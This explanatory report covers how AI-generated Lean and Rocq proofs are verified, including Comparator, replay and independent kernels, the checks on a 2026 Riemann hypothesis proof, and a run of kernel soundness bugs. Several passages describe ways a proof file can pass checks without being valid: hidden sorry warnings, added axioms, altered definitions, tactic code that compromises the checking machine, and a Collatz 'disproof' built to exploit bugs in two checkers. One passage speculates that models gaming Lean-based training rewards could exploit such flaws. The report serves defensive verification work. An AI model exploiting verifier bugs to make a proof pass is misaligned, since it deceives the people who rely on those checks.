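Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 that the loop of generating proofs and checking them in Lean could produce difficult proofs. It was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean, taking up to three days on some. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard. The timeline on Lean's website dates the *Nature* paper about this result to November 2025.

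General-purpose models now run the loop on a much larger scale. Anthropic says that in 2026 Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and that the final proof used 29,500 of them.

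Claude had a known proof to follow in that case. The open conjectures in OEIS Open, Adamczewski's benchmark from August 2026, have no known proofs to follow or to compare a submission with, so a grader must rely on the Lean proof alone.

### Why compiling is too weak a test

While the model is working, the usual sign of success is that the file compiles, meaning Lean reports no errors. This is useful feedback, but a file can compile without proving the intended theorem.

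A proof that compiles may still be unfinished, because Lean reports `sorry` only as a warning, and in a large project the warning may come from a lemma thousands of files away from the main theorem. The file may also add a false axiom or change a definition that the theorem uses.

Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics, which are programs that anyone can write. According to the Lean manual, tactics can perform arbitrary actions, so a malicious file could compromise the computer that compiles it. Later checks on that computer would then be unreliable.

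The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This looks like a precaution so far, since Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. But even without intending to deceive, a model that tries enough variations and keeps whatever compiles may end up with a file that compiles for the wrong reason, and nobody can read millions of lines to find out.

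### From check marks to Comparator

The Lean manual describes four levels of checking. Each one covers everything the previous level does and adds something.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor, or a build without errors or warnings | Catches an unfinished proof of the theorem itself, and honest bugs in tactics | The imported files and their axioms |
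| `#print axioms` | Catches unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere among the theorem's dependencies | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| Replay with `lean4checker` | Catches theorems that Lean recorded without a proper kernel check | The format of the compiled files, and that the build did not compromise the computer |
| Comparator | Catches a changed statement, and protects against code that runs during the build | The trusted copy of the statement, the sandbox, Comparator itself, the kernel and Lean's logic |

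Replay is necessary because parts of Lean outside the kernel can access the record of theorems the kernel has accepted. A bug in how Lean handles parallel work could corrupt this record, and a tactic could use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel has not checked. When Lean builds a project, it saves the declarations and proofs in compiled files. `lean4checker` reads these files and rechecks each declaration with the kernel, optionally starting from an empty record. The manual recommends doing this routinely, but warns that the tool does not validate the format of the files, so a determined attacker could still get past it with a corrupted file.

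Comparator deals with the remaining problems by keeping the statement and the proof apart. The Lean FRO originally developed it for the AIMO series of competitions, in which language models solve mathematical problems. Whoever wants the theorem writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and leaves out the proof. For `even_add`, it would be:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

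theorem even_add (m n : Nat) :
    IsEven m → IsEven n → IsEven (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The model supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to its documentation, *Comparator* builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what running code can change. It then exports the results as plain data containing the declarations and proof terms, but no tactics or other code that could run.

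Comparator works only with the exports and avoids opening compiled files directly, because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, where a corrupted one might do damage. It checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both exports and that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list, normally the standard three. It then replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel.

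The comparison includes the definitions that the statement uses. If the solution used the faulty definition of `IsEven` from earlier, `∃ k, n = k`, the kernel would accept it, but Comparator would reject it because the definition differs from the one in the challenge file. Comparator could not detect the error if the challenge file itself contained the wrong definition. A person therefore has to read the challenge file, or take its contents from a source that people have already examined.

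The guarantee also depends on not compiling the solution on the same computer before running Comparator, which the documentation warns could alter the challenge. The manual describes a version of Comparator that used only Lean's official kernel. The current documentation adds an option to also run nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, so that a false proof would have to pass both checks.

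Some tasks leave part of the statement open. The solver might have to supply a number greater than 37, or decide whether a conjecture is true. Comparator permits such gaps and checks that whatever fills them has the right type and uses no forbidden axioms. These checks are enough for the number, since 38 with a proof that 37 < 38 is a correct answer, but not for the conjecture, because an answer that merely restates the question can pass them. The documentation therefore requires another check for these tasks, possibly by a person. Alternatively, whoever sets the task can fix two statements in advance, the conjecture and its negation, and accept a proof of either.

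### Other tools for the same job

*SafeVerify* also compares a submission with a trusted target, but works on files that the user has already compiled. It replays both files through the kernel, then checks that each declaration in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and that the submission uses only the standard axioms. Definitions must also have the same content unless the target left them unfinished.

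That exception can cover more than a task's author expects. If a complete function g in the target calls an unfinished function f, SafeVerify treats g as unfinished too, and the submission may change g's content. The documentation suggests making f an input to g, so that submissions can't change g's definition.

SafeVerify does not isolate the build, so its documentation recommends compiling submissions in a sandbox first. It also does not replay imported files by default. These limits matter less when the imports are official copies of Mathlib and the submission is a single file, as in many benchmarks. PutnamBench's maintainers have used SafeVerify to check some submissions to their leaderboard for university competition problems. SafeVerify also has versions for the older Lean releases used in several AI systems' published proofs, including Seed Prover's solutions to problems from the 2025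 Olympiad.

AXLE, an online service from the company Axiom Math, checks Lean proofs against a given statement on the company's servers, which users therefore also have to trust. Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`), is closer to Lean's replay. It rechecks compiled files and the libraries they depend on, and can list the axioms. It does not compare the theorem with a trusted statement. One way to make this comparison in Rocq is to write the statement in a separate file, give the submitted theorem as its proof, and see whether the kernel accepts it.

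### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge posted his Lean proof on his website on 20 November 2026, along with a four-page note. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or about a hundred lines per file.

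There were good reasons to want outside checks. Enter.co reports that Alpöge had spent about six weeks on the problem with his employer's model and announced the result a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible".

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, had set out four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. They were whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published on 21 November and endorsed by the Lean FRO, answers these questions in turn and certifies the proof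 as correct. Much of the detail comes from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT.

All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and Sutherland's run finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. This rules out missing files, broken imports and proofs that fail. According to the joint statement, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export, so the result did not depend on one person's computer.

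Compilation alone would have been weak evidence here, because Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in that version and all earlier stable ones. The security company used the bug to make Lean accept a very short "proof" of the theorem.

For each of the release's five main theorems, `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms. This rules out unfinished lemmas and added assumptions anywhere in the code that the theorems rely on. It also rules out `native_decide`, which would have added an axiom to the list. Sutherland found 15 axioms in the whole environment, all declared in Lean's own core files.

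The definition of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib, so a modified copy could have changed its meaning. Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files that the proof uses, and 378 more from Mathlib's dependencies, with the official copies. All of them matched byte for byte.

To check which statement Alpöge had proved, members of the community wrote a challenge file containing the theorem. The file imports only Mathlib, so nothing in it came from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that his theorem is the one in the challenge, so his library does not prove a different statement under the same name. The comparison doesn't show whether Mathlib's wording expresses what Riemann meant, but experts in Lean and number theory had already examined that question.

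The other four theorems include the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians often call this statement the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Alpöge does, but the name can also refer to a statement about a much wider class of functions, which the proof does not cover.

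**Replay and independent checkers.** The table shows the results that Sutherland had by 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, through `leanchecker` | Compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean4Lean | Compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
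| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined to give a verdict |
| Lean's kernel | Full export | Still running, on one thread |

The replay rules out theorems that entered the library without a kernel check. The other checkers make it very unlikely that the proof depends on a bug in Lean's kernel, since programs that different people wrote in different languages would all need to have the same bug. con-leche, which Breitner had only just created, also comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

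The two bundled checkers that declined were older versions that did not support one of the inductive types in the proof; they had not found an error.

**Isolated rebuild.** By 22 November somebody had also rebuilt the project on a computer without a network connection. According to Enter.co, the rebuild reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export exactly. The match rules out that the export contained anything downloaded during the build or that someone altered it afterwards. It does not show that the proof is valid, because code that misbehaved the same way every time would also produce identical files. Only the checkers can establish its validity, and they read the export without running any of Alpöge's code.

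### Conflicting accounts of the checks

The published accounts do not fully agree on whether Lean's official kernel had accepted the export by 21 November. The joint statement of that date lists it among the checkers that had. But according to *Гипотеза Римана*, a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, Sutherland's log showed that run still in progress a day later, along with the complete run of Comparator. This version of the log dates from 16:10 UTC on 22 November, according to menow.fr. The statement may refer to a run on another computer, or to the replay of the compiled files, which used the same kernel and had finished on the first day.

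The discrepancy hardly affects the case for the proof. Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately, and two other checkers, nanoda and con-leche, had accepted the full export. The unfinished runs would mainly have helped if the compiled files didn't match the export and both of those checkers had also missed a bug.

Enter.co also credits both nanoda and con-leche with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, but the joint statement gives that guarantee only for con-leche and con-ron. nanoda's verdict is valuable instead because its author wrote the checker separately from the others.

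Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. The verdicts came from the checkers; if they had come from Claude, its involvement would be a serious objection. Sutherland also published the export, the commands and digital fingerprints of the files so that others could repeat the checks, which takes a computer with roughly 100 GB of memory, or half that for con-leche alone. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

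### Understanding and official recognition

Two days after the release, hardly anyone doubted that the proof was correct. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to Enter.co.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines Alpöge's approach. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge based his account of Claude's part on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". A machine-written draft of the full argument runs to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only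 the Lean code.

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI and released an incomplete proof of his own on the same day. Conrad's objection is about how mathematicians ought to behave, so it would apply even if every checker accepted the proof.

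Whether the lack of understanding matters depends on how people want to use the result. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer require that assumption, even if nobody understands why it holds. Other benefits require an explanation. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Work on an explanation began at once, and by 22 November Rubinstein had released a draft exposition of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

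On that date the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Lean files on a personal website probably don't qualify, so the two years have probably not begun. Machine checking does not replace any of these conditions, though it should make general acceptance easier.

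### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because its formal statement already existed. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. The Next Web counted 722 in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), while Mehta gives 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors.

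The tools in this section can check a proof only after somebody has formalised it. Until then, an expert has to read the manuscript, and few areas of mathematics have enough experts to referee hundreds of new papers at once.

A manuscript with a Lean proof can go through the same checks as Alpöge's, but the theorem's statement may need much more attention. A theorem about specialised objects may use definitions that are not in Mathlib. If the model wrote those definitions too, there is no trusted copy to compare them with, so someone who knows the subject has to read them before a match with a challenge file is meaningful. Mehta cautions that even the computer checks on such results can go wrong.

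Experts who read a proof can also find things that no checker reports. On the day of the release, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros of the zeta function at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. They found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said that it used many things "that people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put together.

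## How often are the checkers themselves wrong?

All the checks described so far depend on a kernel that rejects bad proofs, and the kernels of both Lean and Rocq have accepted proofs of false statements. Rocq's developers have recorded nearly three critical bugs a year over two decades. Lean's kernel had a much cleaner record until the summer of 2026, when its developers fixed six soundness bugs in about a month. People had found at least four of the six with the help of AI models.

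Almost all of these bugs take deliberate effort to exploit, so they pose little danger to a mathematician who is honestly trying to prove a theorem. They matter more when an untrusted model wrote the proof.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, which Rocq's developers keep with the source code, lists critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0 (2004). The edition that came with version 8.20 in 2024 has 56 entries, of which 50 had been fixed and six were still open. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who built MetaRocq's verified checker, gave a lower rate in 2020 of about one critical bug a year. The file's count is generous because it includes conflicts between library axioms and faults in `Print Assumptions`.

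Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the code that checks whether two terms are equal, which includes the fast evaluators. Only five are listed under the module system, although bugs listed elsewhere can also involve modules.

In 2008 Bruno Barras fixed an error that had probably been in Coq since the 1990s. The guard condition, which tests that recursive functions terminate, mixed up variables. The developers thought users were unlikely to run into this by chance. They were more concerned about a bug that Enrico Tassi found in 2014, which a user could have triggered by mistake. Coq was leaving some constraints on modules out of its compiled files. Tassi noticed when he ran the separate checker `coqchk` on the Mathematical Components library, and he changed Coq to save the constraints.

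In March 2026 Tristan Stérin gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 some expert tips and had it look for more ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and Lean. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

The two counts are not comparable. Rocq's kernel has more places to look for bugs because it handles modules, recursion and fast evaluation. Lean leaves these to code outside its kernel, where errors can still mislead users. The seven ways to prove a falsehood may also come from fewer than seven bugs, since an OpenAI agent later produced two distinct exploits from one bug in Lean. Lean's kernel also almost certainly had at least one undetected bug in March, because Lean4Lean, which Carneiro ported from the kernel and presented in 2024, has one of the bugs fixed that July.

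Two more Rocq bugs entered the public list of security vulnerabilities on 24 August 2026. One was again in the guard condition. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026), when several functions were defined together, the test checked each function's calls to itself but could miss calls between functions. Rocq could therefore accept a function that never terminates, which can be used to prove any statement. The bug appeared in Coq 8.20, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixes it.

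The other bug concerned universes. A type of all types that contained itself would lead to a contradiction, much like Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Lean and Rocq therefore arrange types in levels called universes, and each universe belongs only to higher ones. Rocq lets users switch off the check on these levels inside a module. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026) describes how the kernel could then go on accepting terms that broke the universe rule while Rocq reported that the check was back on. No fix was available when the entry appeared.

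Neither advisory names the person who found the bug. In both cases, `Print Assumptions` reports that the false theorem depends on no axioms, so an auditor who relied on that command would miss the problem.

### Six bugs in Lean's kernel

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean 4's kernel is more complicated, and in July 2026 people began finding bugs in it in quick succession.

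The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with discovering a bug in Lean's kernel. The kernel did not check one kind of declaration for free variables, which are variables the declaration uses but never introduces. It already made this check for definitions and theorems, and the fix of 22 July extended it to this kind. To exploit the bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator keeps such programs out of that process, so its users were safe from this bug.

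They were vulnerable to the bug that came to light a few days later. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 3, for example, gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda.

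skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account, according to which the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. One was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, such as a type of trees in which each tree stores its branches in a list of trees. The kernel replaces such a type with a simpler auxiliary one before checking it. Some parameters disappeared in the process, and their values escaped type checking. nanoda did check those values, but it had a different bug in how it checked projections, the operations that take one component out of a structure. The proof was constructed so that the part the kernel skipped was also a part that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

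Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and the kernel now type-checks the missing values. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a corrected version of nanoda had come out the week before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models had become strong enough to find them.

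*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for the release that fixed the bug, warns that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. Anyone checking possibly malicious proofs should therefore update nanoda as well as Lean.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for two more soundness bugs in the kernel, without naming who found them. The kernel could fail to recognise that a type might belong to `Prop`, the universe of statements, and this bug also affected Comparator. The kernel also accepted names that could clash with the ones it generates for nested inductive types, which it now rejects.

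Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a false statement, which he had found using the company's internal models. Two of the bugs were in the kernel. The fixes reached users on 21 August, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

The first of these came from a shortcut for comparing terms. The kernel grouped terms it had found definitionally equal, so if a matched b and b matched c, it treated a and c as equal without comparing them. But definitional equality in Lean is not always transitive. This was harmless until the shortcut made the kernel's results depend on the order of its earlier comparisons. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has compared directly.

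Selsam's other kernel bug was in the test for whether a term is a proposition, which returned "no" when the result was inconclusive. A wrong "no" is dangerous because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If users could extract numbers from proofs, two equal proofs might yield 0 and 1, and then 0 would equal 1. The kernel blocks the extraction of data from proofs, but a wrong "no" bypassed this protection. The kernel now rejects the term if the test is inconclusive.

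None of these bugs seems to have invalidated existing mathematics. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* reports that version 4.35.0 of the kernel, which includes all these fixes, still accepts Mathlib.

### Errors outside the kernel

Selsam's remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every program written in Lean. The runtime counts the references to each object, and this count could overflow on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory. The overflow corrupted the kernel's data badly enough that the kernel accepted a proof of `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that the runtime now freezes the count instead. Lean also now requires a newer version of GMP, an external library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could cause wrong results in rare cases.

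Trail of Bits's short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem also used a bug outside the kernel. For an extreme input, the logical definition of a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string gave the empty string, while the compiled version gave the whole string. `native_decide` relied on the compiled version, so its result contradicted the definition, which made any theorem provable.

The company's researchers found the mismatch while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The developer hargoniX proposed a fix for a related memory problem about 90 minutes after their report, and Rob23oba corrected the mismatch itself within five days. Skrivan and Morrison (2023) dealt with an earlier problem of this kind, in which compiled evaluation let a proof use a function whose result depended on the outside world. Morrison fixed it by hiding the definition of the type that represents the outside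 world.

Users need different methods to detect these bugs. `#print axioms` exposes Trail of Bits' false proof because it lists the axiom that `native_decide` added. It cannot expose a kernel bug, which needs no extra axiom. Only a different checker can do that, and it can catch the runtime bug only if it doesn't run on Lean's runtime.

### Independent checkers

If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. The bugs of 2026 show why real checkers do worse than this. The table compares nanoda and Lean4Lean on four of the bugs in the official system.

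| Bug in the official system | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types (Collatz) | Free of this bug, but an older version had another that let the proof through | Shared the bug |
| Shortcut for comparing terms | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
| Test for propositions | Also accepted the false proof | Believed to be free of the bug |
| Overflow in the runtime | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

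One reason is that some checkers derive from the same code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as derived directly from the C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". nanoda's author wrote it separately, but it still had the same flaw in the test for propositions.

The Collatz proof shows another limit. An honest error gets past two checkers only if it happens to trigger a bug in each, but someone who knows of an unrelated bug in each can write one proof that exploits both. Adding another checker makes this harder, but multiplying the checkers' error rates no longer gives the chance that a false proof passes.

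The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, encourages people to write more. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers there in February. By late November the Arena had 36 entries, in languages including Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It runs each on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven entries accept none of the invalid proofs, though some give no verdict on many cases. The other nine accept at least one invalid proof. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to running several checkers. The fastest, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of computing time, while the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes.

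A perfect score has limited value because the Arena's tests can only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of. Breitner reports that in February the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean could all pass every test, though not all at the same time. By August people had found a soundness bug in each.

The 36 entries are also not fully independent checkers. Several are variants of one another, and AI models may have written others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that Claude Code wrote entirely. That checker accepts two of the invalid proofs. If the same model writes a proof and several of the checkers, the same mistakes about Lean's rules could appear in all of them.

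### Checkers with correctness proofs

One can prove a checker correct instead of comparing it with other checkers. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of programming errors, but it still depends on some assumptions.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. His argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "this theory does not prove G". If the theory proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So a consistent theory does not prove G. This reasoning also works inside the theory, so the theory proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent theory does not do.

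A proof that a checker is correct must assume something beyond the theory being checked, or cover only part of it. If Lean's standard axioms alone could prove that a checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts a proof of `False`, then Lean would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. A partial proof is still possible. For instance, Lean has infinitely many universes, but any single proof uses finitely many. Lean can in principle use higher universes to prove that the part with ten universes is consistent, but it cannot do this for all universes at once.

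The table sets out how four projects deal with this limit.

| Checker | What people have proved | What they assume | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4Lean, for Lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's typing rules | Some properties of Lean's type theory that nobody has yet proved | The rest of the checker, including nested inductive types, and the consistency of the rules |
| con-leche and con-ron, for Lean | The checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement | Set theory | Proofs that the checker declines to judge, and the hardware |
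| MetaRocq, for Rocq | The checker accepts exactly what a formal version of Rocq's core rules allows | Computation on well-typed terms always terminates, and the guard condition behaves as it should | The code that tests the guard condition, the fast evaluators and most of the module system |
| Candle, for HOL Light | Every theorem that the machine code produces is true under the standard interpretation of the logic | A universe of sets that includes an infinite one, and a processor that behaves as modelled | Proofs in Lean or Rocq |

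MetaRocq's developers cannot use Rocq to prove their assumption about termination, because that assumption implies that the core rules are consistent. MetaRocq's proof also doesn't cover the test of the guard condition or what happens when a module closes, which is where the two Rocq vulnerabilities of August were.

In 2019 Carneiro proved by hand that Lean's theory is consistent if ordinary set theory stays consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is added. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinity large enough for the sets below it to serve as one of Lean's universes. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had formalised a proof that Lean's rules are sound in set theory as of January 2026. That autumn, con-leche appeared with a formal guarantee of this kind. In the Arena it declines three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones.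 This does not weaken the guarantee, which covers only the proofs it accepts.

con-leche is itself written in Lean, so anyone who runs it normally relies on Lean's compiler and runtime as well. A theorem about the function that con-leche's author wrote does not rule out a bug like the overflow in the runtime. con-ron, which is written in Rust, avoids the Lean runtime but needs a Rust compiler. Candle's proof goes further in this respect because it covers the machine code. Kumar is one of Candle's authors, and he used the Collatz episode to help launch a company that uses it. But HOL Light has a simpler logic than Lean, and Candle cannot read a Lean proof without a translation.

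Each of these correctness proofs also needs its own checker. HOL4, another proof assistant, checked the proof for Candle. A bug in HOL4 could in principle have let through a false theorem about Candle, but only if it affected that particular proof.

### The case for simpler kernels

Paulson, who has spent decades developing Isabelle, discussed the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He was careful not to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find more. His title refers to a relevant difference in design.

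Isabelle follows the LCF approach, named after a system by Robin Milner (Paulson 2017, *Computational Logic*). The kernel consists of a few functions that implement the rules of logic, and the programming language ensures that nothing else can create a theorem. Users can write any code to find proofs, but that code has to call the kernel's functions for every step. In Isabelle's most widely used logic, this also applies to inductive types. If a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs suitable objects from existing types and then proves the principle of induction for trees as an ordinary theorem, so if the program makes a mistake, the proof fails.

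Lean's kernel must itself check the definition of each inductive type and correctly generate the rules for recursion and induction that it then relies on. Two of the six kernel bugs were in its treatment of nested inductive types, and the exploits of the term-comparison shortcut also used an inductive type. Moving this work out of the kernel would turn most such bugs into failed proofs.

People who want programs and proofs in one language have good reasons for the larger kernel. In Lean and Rocq, a user can define a function on trees, run it, and prove things about it, and the kernel can compute with it. Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem depended on this. Isabelle's kernel performs each step of a calculation as a separate inference, which is much slower unless one adds a trusted evaluator. Its types also cannot depend on values, so a matrix's type cannot include a row count that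 the program computes. If Lean built inductive types from simpler parts, many equations that now hold by computation would need proofs.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models is meant to provide some of the benefits of both. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms and checks the translations, while users write Lean as before. It caught both exploits of the shortcut. Its Arena entry, ind-models, classifies all 247 test proofs correctly and takes 36.0 minutes on Mathlib, only slightly longer than the official kernel. Paulson's complaint about the official kernel still stands, because that kernel is as large as before. But the result suggests that handling inductive types more cautiously need not make checking much slower.

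### A bet on the next false proof

The Collatz disproof did not fool people for long, as both its reviewers and Claude found the trick. In 2026, two people who work on formal verification, writing as Max and Thomas on the forum LessWrong, bet $256 on whether a later one will fool people for longer.

Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a seemingly significant result, the proof passes Comparator, and experts take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on the proof in the Lean community's online chat. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

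Max expects companies to train models heavily on Lean because it can score their proofs automatically. Models trained this way often learn to exploit the scoring, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of their soundness bugs while trying to cheat in training, rather than because someone asked them to look. He has also learned from his work in computer security that attackers find weaknesses nobody had considered, including in the physics of memory chips.

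Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and more models that exploit them, but thinks the community would notice in time. Without running any of the attacker's code, experts can examine the exported proof that Comparator checks. They can also look at a suspicious term in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel will often fail elsewhere. For example, the faulty declaration in the Collatz proof causes an error when written out as ordinary Lean source and recompiled.

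That is a good argument about small exploits, but it is weaker for a proof with millions of lines, where an odd declaration is harder to find unless somebody already suspects the proof and automates the search. Thomas acknowledges that models can now produce code on this scale and that the combination worries him.

He also admits that he has said little about wrong statements in the trusted files, which seem to me more likely to make him lose.

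## How are large formal libraries built?

Before anyone can prove a theorem in Lean or Rocq, someone has to define every concept in its statement. `even_add` needed only one definition beyond ordinary arithmetic, but research mathematics needs far more. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot finished a definition of perfectoid spaces in Lean. Peter Scholze had introduced these geometric objects in 2011, and they let number theorists move some hard problems into a setting where the arithmetic is simpler. The definition depends on more than 3,000 others, including those of topological spaces, rings and sheaves. With it, Lean users could state theorems about perfectoid spaces, but they still had to prove them.

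A formal library collects definitions and checked theorems about them, so that each new project doesn't have to start again. Mathlib, the largest for Lean, still has gaps. In August 2026 Buzzard's team released *The Annals Challenge* (Xena, 2026), which contains formal statements of 50 theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in the 2020s. The team had to write many new definitions and get them into Mathlib just to state these theorems. De Moura estimated in April 2026 that Mathlib was missing fewer than 1,000 of the definitions that modern research needs. His estimate covers only definitions, which are of little use until the library also has the basic theorems about them.

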